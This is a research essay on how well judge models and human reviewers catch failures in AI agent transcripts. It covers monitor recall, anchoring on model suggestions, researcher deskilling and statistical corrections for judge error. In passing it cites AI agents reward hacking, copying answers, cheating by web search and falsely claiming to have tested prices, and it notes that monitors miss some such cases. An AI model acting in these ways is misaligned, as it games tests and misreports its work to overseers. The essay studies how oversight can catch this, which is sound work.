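Anthropic has since built tools that, in tests, blocked all the actions in its October report. As with the wide scan, this measures recall only on cases the company had already found. Anthropic seems to recognize this limit, because it has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

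### What people and models each found

TRAIL and MALT both treat human labels as correct. They can therefore show that models miss errors people caught, but not how often people miss errors a model would catch.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 comes somewhat closer to a comparison. The number of reward hacks its monitor caught was consistent with the recall measured on MALT, but the monitor missed a few obvious ones that METR found by other methods. Those methods may not have involved reading transcripts from beginning to end. For example, a person can find the right transcript by noticing an implausibly good score.

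Automated analysis has also caught things that people missed, such as the leaked test tasks that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team hadn't suspected.

Together, these cases make it hard to claim that a model can replace direct reading without loss. They are weaker evidence that people read better than models, because in several of them nobody had read the transcript. People helped instead by being suspicious of a score, knowing a fact about the task or deciding to look in a different place.

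A direct comparison would give people and judge models the same unlabeled transcripts and let each flag whatever seemed wrong. Other reviewers would then check every flag without knowing where it came from and count the real problems that only one side had found. Deshpande and colleagues paid their annotators $12.66 per transcript, so a second human reading of all 148 would cost less than $2,000 at the same rate. Hiring expert researchers and checking the flags would cost more, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of running most large evaluations.

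## Do researchers who use these tools read less, or read worse?

An analysis tool that misses very little could still lead its users to open fewer transcripts, or to open just as many and notice less in each. No published study appears to have tracked AI researchers' reading before and after they started using a tool, so the evidence for both effects is indirect. It is stronger for reading worse than for reading less. People who see a model's labels tend to adopt them, and people who let a model do their work tend to understand the result less well. The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is much weaker.

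Software that displays transcripts could easily fill part of this gap by recording which ones a person opens and for how long. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data mostly captures people using skills they already have, while experiments that can measure learning are small. A viewing log would be similarly limited, since it could show that a researcher spent ten minutes on the web-shop transcript but not whether they noticed the copied answers. The paper doesn't claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

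### What Anthropic's staff reported

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Anthropic (2025), which surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analyzed 200,000 internal transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code. The study is about programming, not reading transcripts for research. Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and 42% had it explain existing code every day. They would presumably have read some of that code themselves before.

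People also stepped in less often. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of tool calls without human input rose from about 10 to 21. These figures don't show how much of the agent's work people read between messages.

In the interviews, some staff worried about losing what they used to learn by accident. One explained that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading a lot of documents and code that turn out to be irrelevant, which builds a picture of how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so people do less of this reading. A researcher who follows a report's link to a cited passage and never reads the thirty steps before it could miss the same kind of knowledge. Anthropic calls the wider worry a "paradox of supervision" because people need coding skills to supervise Claude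 but may lose them by relying on it. Some engineers occasionally do a task without Claude to stay in practice.

Other staff disagreed. One said they learned faster because they could test ideas faster. Another admitted to getting worse at software engineering but thought the skills would come back if they were ever needed. A third estimated that at least 70% of their work had become reviewing and revising code, which suggests that they now read more code, although reading other people's code is not the same as reading a model's.

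These are self-reports that employees gave to their employer. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, first asks for the respondent's name, which may have discouraged people from admitting that they had stopped checking things. It also asks them to estimate how they worked a year earlier. They were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which are far behind current models, so staff probably delegate more today.

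### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen while a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Doctors then used the software on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after, 1,443 in total. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. The share of these examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

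This was a non-randomized before-and-after comparison. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the patients in the two periods differed and that statistical adjustment may not have removed the effect of those differences. The study also doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If they had started to hurry, the drop would reflect less care, which is easier to restore than lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only this study as direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after exposure to AI.

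A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

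| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI fell to 0.69 times their earlier level. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the matching figure for polyps was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely in that group, although a small one is possible. The trial is less informative about the inexperienced doctors, because some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

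Pedersen and colleagues think the difference may come from timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Both findings could be right if the effect is real but fades. The Norwegian team also cites an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. A habit of looking less widely would probably fade faster than a loss of skill.

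Researchers who analyze transcripts are more like the Polish doctors, because they keep their tools and only sometimes read without them. The comparison is loose in other ways, since a doctor looks for a known kind of growth in real time, while a researcher can reread a transcript as often as necessary but may not know what to look for.

What the tool adds when it's on also matters. Budzyń and colleagues cite a summary of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. A doctor who always has the software might find more growths overall, even after getting worse at finding them unaided. A researcher could reasonably accept the same trade for behaviors that a judge model detects well, but not for behaviors it misses, where the researcher's own reading may be the only check.

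### Work that its owner doesn't understand

The evidence on learning is more consistent. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI help prevents people from developing the skills they would need to supervise AI. According to Anthropic, 52 mostly junior software engineers were randomly assigned to use an unfamiliar programming library either with an AI assistant or by writing the code by hand. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and those who had worked by hand averaged 67%. The assistant saved about two minutes, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the part of the quiz closest to reading a transcript for faults.

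How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |

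The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly better than the group without AI. A researcher could imitate them by treating a model's report as a starting point and checking it against the transcripts. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

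*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand work that an agent has done for them. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some had an agent that edited their files, and others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets of code. Students with the agent built more accurate games in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code. Those who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand less than those who didn't.

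The agent showed students each change and summarized what it had done, so they had what they needed to follow its work. Docent's plans and citations give researchers a similar opportunity, which they can also ignore. But the students didn't know they would be asked questions, and they had little reason to study code that worked. A researcher who expects to defend a finding has a better reason to check it. Students who used the agent accurately reported that they understood less, but they still preferred it because it was quick and easy.

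In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who had asked did worse once it was unavailable, though some of them may have been struggling anyway.

These experiments are short, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site over several years. It distinguishes people who use AI instead of practicing from people who use it to practice more. Two programmers can hand in the same AI-assisted solution and have learned very different amounts. Likewise, two researchers could submit the same report on 10,000 transcripts, and their colleagues couldn't tell from it which of them would notice if the next report were wrong.

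### Trusting a tool that usually works

Automation takes over routine work and leaves people with the exceptions, according to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), as summarized in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). People then lose the routine practice that would have prepared them for the exceptions. A researcher who reads only the transcripts that a judge model flags as difficult loses this practice too, because reading easy transcripts is how they learn what a normal run looks like.

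Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Many also said their work had shifted from doing tasks to checking and adapting what the AI produced.

The survey relies on people's own descriptions of their thinking, and it can't show that confidence caused them to think less. Checking a tool less can also be sensible if the tool is reliable. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who uses an AI's text unchanged may have thought hard before deciding to leave it alone. Trust that was justified for one set of transcripts becomes a problem when researchers carry it over to another. For example, a team might rely for months on a judge model that detects refusals almost perfectly, then ask it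 about deception without checking it as carefully.

### Agreeing with the machine

The strongest evidence that automated analysis makes people read differently comes from a labeling experiment. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers label excerpts from community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts about Covid and vaccination in New York. Five workers labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw labels suggested by a language model, which they could reject.

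Workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had picked, while those who saw its suggestions chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the page displayed them. Telling people the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent this. The suggestions also changed the findings. Without them, workers marked four excerpts as showing that someone had based a vaccine decision on data. With them, workers marked 19, so one of the rarest motives in the set became one of the more common ones.

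This is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It makes human review a poor test of the model. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against labels from people who hadn't seen its suggestions, its average F1 score was 0.47. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen the suggestions. The anchored labels aren't necessarily wrong, since the workers often disagreed with each other even without suggestions, and GPT-4's suggestions may sometimes have included a theme they had missed.

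Some of the figures for judge models may have the same problem. Reviewers on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and at Atla agreed with most of a judge's flags, but they were reviewing what a model had already marked as a fault. Husain and Shankar's rule of reading before seeing suggestions would avoid this.

The workers spent longer on each New York excerpt when they saw suggestions, an average of 66 to 91 seconds compared with 54 without them, partly because they had to answer an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Schroeder and colleagues cite another study in which people who labeled text with AI support also took longer. Someone who checked only reading times would therefore have seen no sign of a problem, even though the labels had moved a long way toward the model's.

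The experiment used older models and crowd workers with no stake in the results. Schroeder and colleagues say that experts might resist suggestions better, but they didn't test this. Anchoring should also matter less for factual questions, such as whether an agent opened a certain file, than for questions that require more interpretation, such as whether it was trying to deceive someone.

### Whether readers should agree

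In 2024, Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett gave a broader version of this warning. They worry that scientists who rely on AI will have "illusions of understanding", thinking they understand more than they do. As Schroeder and colleagues summarize it, AI could narrow the range of human judgment and leave science in a state where "we produce more but understand less".

The labeling experiment supports this only in part. Workers with suggestions felt more confident and said they understood the community better, but they did about as well as the others on questions that checked their understanding of the task. Those questions were too easy to reveal a subtle loss of understanding, because the researchers had picked excerpts on which nearly everyone agreed. The workers with suggestions were also no faster, so they didn't produce more.

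Qualitative researchers, whose methods include open coding, are also divided. Some reject generative AI for interpretive analysis, and others defend it. They disagree partly about what a second reader is for. Many researchers treat agreement between readers as a sign that their labels are reliable, and suggestions increase agreement. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five workers chose the same GPT-4 label 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when the page highlighted it. Researchers in some qualitative traditions want readers to differ, because each may see something the others don't, and they consider this kind of agreement a loss.

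People who use these tools still make the final decision, but so did the crowd workers, and they mostly chose what the model had suggested.

AI researchers want readers to agree when counting a failure they have already defined, but when they are still working out which failures exist, five readers who have all seen the same list may find little more than one would. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Choi and others in which analysts listed the topics in a set of texts. Those who had seen a model's list produced different lists from those who hadn't. Listing topics is closer to building a failure taxonomy than labeling is, which suggests that whether researchers read the outputs before or after seeing a model's list matters most while they are still identifying failures.

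### Reasons to expect more reading

All this assumes that people would otherwise have read carefully. Atla says that developers often gloss over or skip error analysis because it is laborious, especially when they have to ship quickly. It argues that automated analysis can guide people to relevant transcripts, and it built its tools so that every automated step also gives the user something to inspect. A team that would have read nothing is better off reading even a few flagged transcripts. However, Atla sells these tools and gives no figures on how much its customers read.

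Some of the searches described earlier fit this argument. Docent led researchers to the AgentHarm run with the telltale folder name, and CAISI's staff read every successful case of cheating that their models reported. In both projects, people spent their reading time on transcripts worth reading. But these teams had good reason to look closely, because they wanted to demonstrate or test a method. Their work is weak evidence of how carefully a researcher with a deadline would read when the report already looks finished.

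Delegated work also doesn't always replace human work. Anthropic's staff estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. A scan of 10,000 transcripts is often work of this kind, and it doesn't reduce how much researchers read if nobody would have read those transcripts anyway.

It is less clear that people use the time they save for harder reading. Anthropic couldn't tell whether its staff's saved time went into more engineering, reviewing Claude's output or something other than work. Some staff saved no time because they had to understand and clean up code they hadn't written.

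Researchers who use these tools could also read more transcripts but a narrower range of them. Someone who opens only the transcripts a tool has flagged gets no practice at noticing what the tool missed, and could become worse at finding new kinds of failure even while reading twice as many transcripts as before.

### An experiment with two hours of human input

In 2026, a researcher handed almost an entire AI experiment to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6. The researcher supplied the idea. Claude simplified it into a two-factor design, wrote the code, generated the inputs and collected 400 model responses. Eight more agents then judged the responses, and Claude drafted the analysis. The work took about a day, including roughly two hours of the researcher's time.

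The judging worked better in some ways than a standard judge model would have. Each of the eight agents read the experiment's design before judging a batch of 50 responses, and one found an error in how the code processed the data. But the other seven didn't report what seems to have been the same problem, although it affected 68% of the runs. A person who opened three runs at random would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one affected run, though they might not have recognized the problem. Claude also began to write an ordinary evaluation script after agreeing with the researcher to use agents instead.

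The researcher concluded that human input had been critical for catching errors like these, making design decisions and challenging how Claude framed the work. The researcher thought neither could have produced the result alone, but that the output was striking for so little human effort. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The account lists only the errors that somebody noticed, so readers can't tell how many others got past both of them.

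Two hours may be enough for someone who already knows how such experiments go wrong. A senior engineer at Anthropic made a similar point about code. They mostly used Claude when they already knew what a right answer should look like, which they had learned by programming "the hard way". They thought someone earlier in their career would have to make a deliberate effort to keep learning instead of accepting whatever the model produced.

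## Can a small checked sample take the place of wide reading?

A person can label a few hundred transcripts and measure how well a judge model's labels match. If they match closely, the judge may be able to read the rest, depending mostly on how common the behavior is. A few hundred careful labels are enough for a good estimate of how often a defined behavior occurs if it appears in a third of runs. If it appears in one run out of 100, the same labels leave the rate almost unknown and reveal very little about what the judge misses.

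### Labels for tuning and labels for testing

In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar recommend building a separate judge for each type of failure and labeling 100 to 200 examples for each. Validation then takes four steps:

1. An expert labels each example as a pass or a fail. Dubois and colleagues add that the expert shouldn't see the judge's answers first.
2. The team splits the labels into three sets. Between 10% and 20% can go into the judge's prompt as worked examples, and the rest form a development set and a test set of equal size.
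3. The team runs the judge on the development set, reads the cases where it disagrees with the expert, revises the prompt and repeats.
4. When the team has finished making changes, it runs the judge once on the test set.

The test set has to stay separate because each revision fits the judge's prompt more closely to the development examples. After many rounds, the judge may do well on those examples and worse on new ones. A team that revises the prompt again after seeing the test results needs a fresh test set.

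The test measures the judge's recall and its true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of harmless transcripts it leaves unflagged, or one minus the false-alarm rate. Accuracy would be misleading because a judge that never flags anything is 99% accurate when the behavior occurs in 1% of transcripts.

For debugging a judge, Husain and Shankar suggest at least 50 passing and 50 failing examples. This is a tight minimum, because splitting the examples would leave only about 20 of each in the test set, and they would prefer 30 to 50. Dubois and colleagues labeled 400 samples for their refusal scanner but consider the right number an open question.

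### Correcting a raw count

Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts show an agent copying answers, and a judge has a recall of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.95.

| | Judge flags it | Judge does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent copied answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Agent did not | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 5.75% of the transcripts, almost six times the true rate. A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for this. The flagged rate has two parts, real cases that the judge catches and harmless transcripts that it wrongly flags:

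flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − TNR) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and which epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + TNR − 1) / (recall + TNR − 1)

Here that is (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0075 / 0.75, which is exactly 1%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, want researchers to publish this corrected figure with a confidence interval. Researchers commonly publish the raw share with no interval. The paper shows that an imperfect judge's raw share is too high for rare behaviors and too low for common ones. For the judge in this example, the dividing line is a true rate of 20%.

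### Why the correction fails for rare behaviors

The correction worked because the example gave the judge's exact TNR. A real team has to estimate it from how many harmless test examples the judge passed. With 50 test examples, the 95% margin of error on a TNR of 0.95 is about 6 points, six times the rate the team is trying to measure. The table below changes only that count.

| Harmless examples passed, out of 50 | Estimated TNR | Corrected rate |
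|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.92 | −3.1% |
| 47 | 0.94 | −0.3% |
| 48 | 0.96 | 2.3% |
| 49 | 0.98 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 7.2% |

None of these is close to 1%, and a negative rate is impossible. A team testing this judge on 50 harmless examples would calculate a negative rate about 46% of the time.

Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. To reduce that to 1 point, the team would have to label about 5,200 harmless transcripts. Reading about 380 random transcripts without using the judge would also give a margin of roughly 1 point. For the correction to be more precise than plain reading at this rate, the judge's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to below about 0.6%.

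The mix of labels also affects the width of the interval. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten examples of each kind, then calculating which mix would narrow the interval most. In this example, the best mix is more than 50 harmless transcripts for every real case. Husain and Shankar's even split makes sense for debugging a judge, because the team needs many failures to learn from, but it is a poor design for measuring a rare behavior.

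This problem arose in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review in which a model classified 65,704 pairs of review items as similar or not. In a check against known answers, the model wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%) as similar. The researchers therefore set the corrected rate of similar pairs to zero whenever the model flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs. If those three errors were bad luck and the real false-alarm rate was 1%, a true rate of 2% would be corrected to zero.

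### Twenty cases among 9,425

A team can remove the false alarms without a formula by reading all 575 flagged transcripts. The team would confirm the 80 real cases but learn nothing about the 20 that the judge missed, which are among the 9,425 unflagged transcripts.

If someone reads 100 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts, the sampling formula gives a 19% chance of finding at least one missed case. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 1,400, or about 1,300 if they never draw the same one twice.

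Finding one missed case doesn't measure the judge's recall, either. A person who read 1,400 unflagged transcripts would typically find three missed cases. The total number of misses could then plausibly be anywhere from 4 to about 60, so recall could be anywhere from 95% down to 58%.

Labeling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts can make a judge look much better than it is. Of 50 flagged transcripts, about seven would be real cases, and 50 unflagged ones would probably contain none, so the judge would appear to catch every real case. To avoid this, the team has to weight each group by its size, so that one miss among the 50 unflagged transcripts counts as about 190 misses in the full set.

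How a team chooses the failing examples in a test set can similarly inflate a judge's measured recall. If 1% of transcripts fail, a person would have to read about 5,000 random transcripts to collect 50 failures, so teams are more likely to search for failures, as METR did for reward hacking, and may miss the subtler ones. If all 50 came from the judge's own flags, its measured recall would be 100%.

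Dubois and colleagues suggest first running a broader scanner, such as one that flags any internet use when the target is cheating by web search. If a broad scanner narrowed the 9,425 transcripts to 500 and kept all 20 misses, someone who read 100 of those transcripts would almost certainly find at least one miss. But the team would then have to trust that the broad scanner hadn't missed any cases.

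The most practical plan for this example is probably to read all 575 flagged transcripts and 300 random unflagged ones. About half the time, the 300 would contain no cases. By the rule of three, the judge would then have missed at most about 94 cases, which puts the true rate between 0.8% and 1.7%. Reading the same number of transcripts at random would turn up about nine cases and only place the rate between about 0.5% and 2%. So the judge makes the reading more productive, but the team still has to read 875 transcripts.

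### Joining a few human labels with many model labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is another way to combine the two kinds of label. A person labels a random sample, and the judge labels both that sample and the full set. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for a refined version called PPI++:

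estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in full set − judge's rate in sample)

If the judge flags a larger share of the sample than of the full set, the sample probably contains too many real cases by chance, so the formula lowers the human rate. The number λ controls the size of this adjustment. When λ is 0, the estimate is just the human rate. PPI++ sets λ to the value that makes the estimate most precise.

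Suppose a person labels 500 of the 10,000 transcripts and finds seven real cases, or 1.4%. The judge flags 6.6% of the sample and 5.75% of the full set. With the best λ, about 0.14, the estimate falls slightly, to 1.3%.

For this judge and a behavior this rare, the method saves very little work because most of the judge's flags are false alarms. It makes 500 human labels about as informative as 550. With λ fixed at 1, the estimate would have about five times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone. If the behavior occurred in 30% of transcripts, the same 500 labels would be about as informative as 1,100.

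Statisticians disagree about which correction to prefer. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan-Gladen. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works when the labeled examples have a different mix of passes and fails from the full set, as when a team deliberately collects failures, provided the judge's recall and TNR are the same in both sets.

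### Using one judge to compare two agents

Recall and TNR can differ between agents. Suppose a second agent also copies answers in 1% of its runs but writes in a style that causes more false flags, lowering the judge's TNR to 0.93. The judge flags 7.7% of its transcripts. A team that corrects this figure with the first agent's TNR of 0.95 would get 3.6% and conclude that the second agent copies answers more than three times as often as the first.

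Fiedler found a more serious case with real data, using judges to mark two models' answers to biology exam questions. He measured each judge with Youden's J (recall + true negative rate − 1), which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. As a judge, Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, a correction that used the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. On math questions, where the judges' J values for the two models were closer, the estimates were fairly reliable.

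The Rogan-Gladen correction also divides by J, so a weak judge magnifies any mismatch between agents. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model before relying on a shared correction. A team comparing ten agents might have to label a few hundred transcripts for each.

### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

A team usually validates one judge model with one prompt, but it could reasonably have chosen others. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how much these choices matter in social science. They used 18 models, with several prompts per task, to repeat 37 labeling tasks from published studies, producing 13 million labels. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than another's.

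A conclusion counted as wrong if only one set of labels, the human or the model's, showed a statistically significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions. The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. Picking conclusions at random would have been wrong about 62% of the time.

The choice of model and prompt also makes it easy to manufacture a result. In 94.4% of cases where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. An honest analyst could manufacture a result by accident, by trying several prompts and keeping the one whose results look most sensible.

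Accurate labels did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, the conclusions were wrong half the time even though the model had an F1 score of 0.93. A few errors can create a false difference between two groups if most of them fall in one group, as happened with the second agent above.

Some of these errors are minor, because a result counts as wrong even if it only just misses significance with human labels and only just reaches it with a model's labels. But errors were also common far from the significance threshold. Larger models did better, though the gains shrank as size increased. The newest models in the study were from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o families, and the texts were mostly short, so the exact error rates may not apply to current judges reading transcripts.

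Human labels were the best protection against false findings. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false findings was around 10%, compared with 30–38% when researchers added uncorrected model labels. Statistical corrections also reduced false findings, but they could raise the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Yet Baumann and colleagues found that 48 of 85 papers recommending language models for such labeling didn't address validation.

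The wording of a safety test's judge prompt can matter just as much. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 assess six models' responses to 400 harmful requests, using 12 judge prompts that shared the same definition of harm. The table shows the share of responses judged harmful under three wordings of a single prompt design.

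| Model under test | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 8.3% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.8% | 4.8% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 3.2% | 5.2% |

The first wording called the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator" and the third a "seasoned content safety specialist". Few people would expect this sort of change to double a model's harmful-response rate. Across all 12 prompts, DeepSeek V3's rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. DeepSeek V3 was always the least safe of the six models, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes swapped ranks.

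Most of the disagreement came from requests involving copyright, where people could reasonably disagree about what counts as harmful. All 12 prompts gave the same rate for harassment. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which wording was right. A team with labels could pick the wording whose results best match them, but would then need a separate test set to check that choice.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Baumann and colleagues' finding that prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the variation their statistical model explained. That figure covers only whether a prompt was detailed and whether it included examples, and the whole model explained just 15% of the variation in wrong conclusions, so individual wordings could still matter.

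Changing the judge model can have a similar effect. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested a prompt meant to stop medical chatbots from giving overconfident answers. The measured drop in unsafe answers was 24.7 percentage points with one judge and 13.1 points with another, on the same responses. Because both results showed a benefit, a researcher could fairly report that the prompt helped, but not how much it helped without finding out which judge was more accurate.

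### Why agreement between judges isn't enough

Comparing two model judges with each other takes less work than comparing them with a person. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, so disagreement is a useful warning. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites an analysis of fourteen published studies in which different models' labels agreed only moderately, and switching models sometimes changed whether a result was significant.

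Agreement between judges is much weaker evidence, because they can share mistakes. Two judges that never flag anything would agree on all 10,000 transcripts and miss all 100 cases. Pilditch and colleagues point out that someone has to compare labels with a trusted standard, usually an expert's own judgment, to show that the labels are valid.

Disagreement can still help a team decide what to read. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave models the same texts under 64 prompts. For most models, the answers varied more on texts that people also disagreed about. Transcripts on which a judge keeps changing its answer are therefore good candidates for a person to read, and may show that the definition is unclear. But Baumann and colleagues found that models were no less likely to produce wrong conclusions on tasks where people agreed closely, so a clear definition doesn't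 guarantee that a judge will apply it correctly.

### Behaviors that nobody has defined

Validation measures how well a judge answers one question. In the web-shop example, a judge could have perfect recall and TNR for copied answers and still miss the agent's false claim that it had tested the prices. Labeling another thousand transcripts for copied answers would not reveal this omission, because the false claim would not affect the score.

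Labelers might notice it, though, as Dubois and colleagues noticed the abandoned tasks while reviewing a scanner with an F1 score of 0.998. A team can make this more likely by asking labelers to write down anything else that seems wrong.

Husain and Shankar advise teams to keep reading transcripts after validation. They suggest reviewing at least 100 fresh ones every two to four weeks and after any major change, such as a new model or prompt. In between, they recommend reading 10 to 20 a week, mostly unusual ones. This should catch new failures that are fairly common, but it would probably miss a failure that occurs in one run out of 1,000. A team that hasn't yet seen such a failure also won't have a judge that checks for it.
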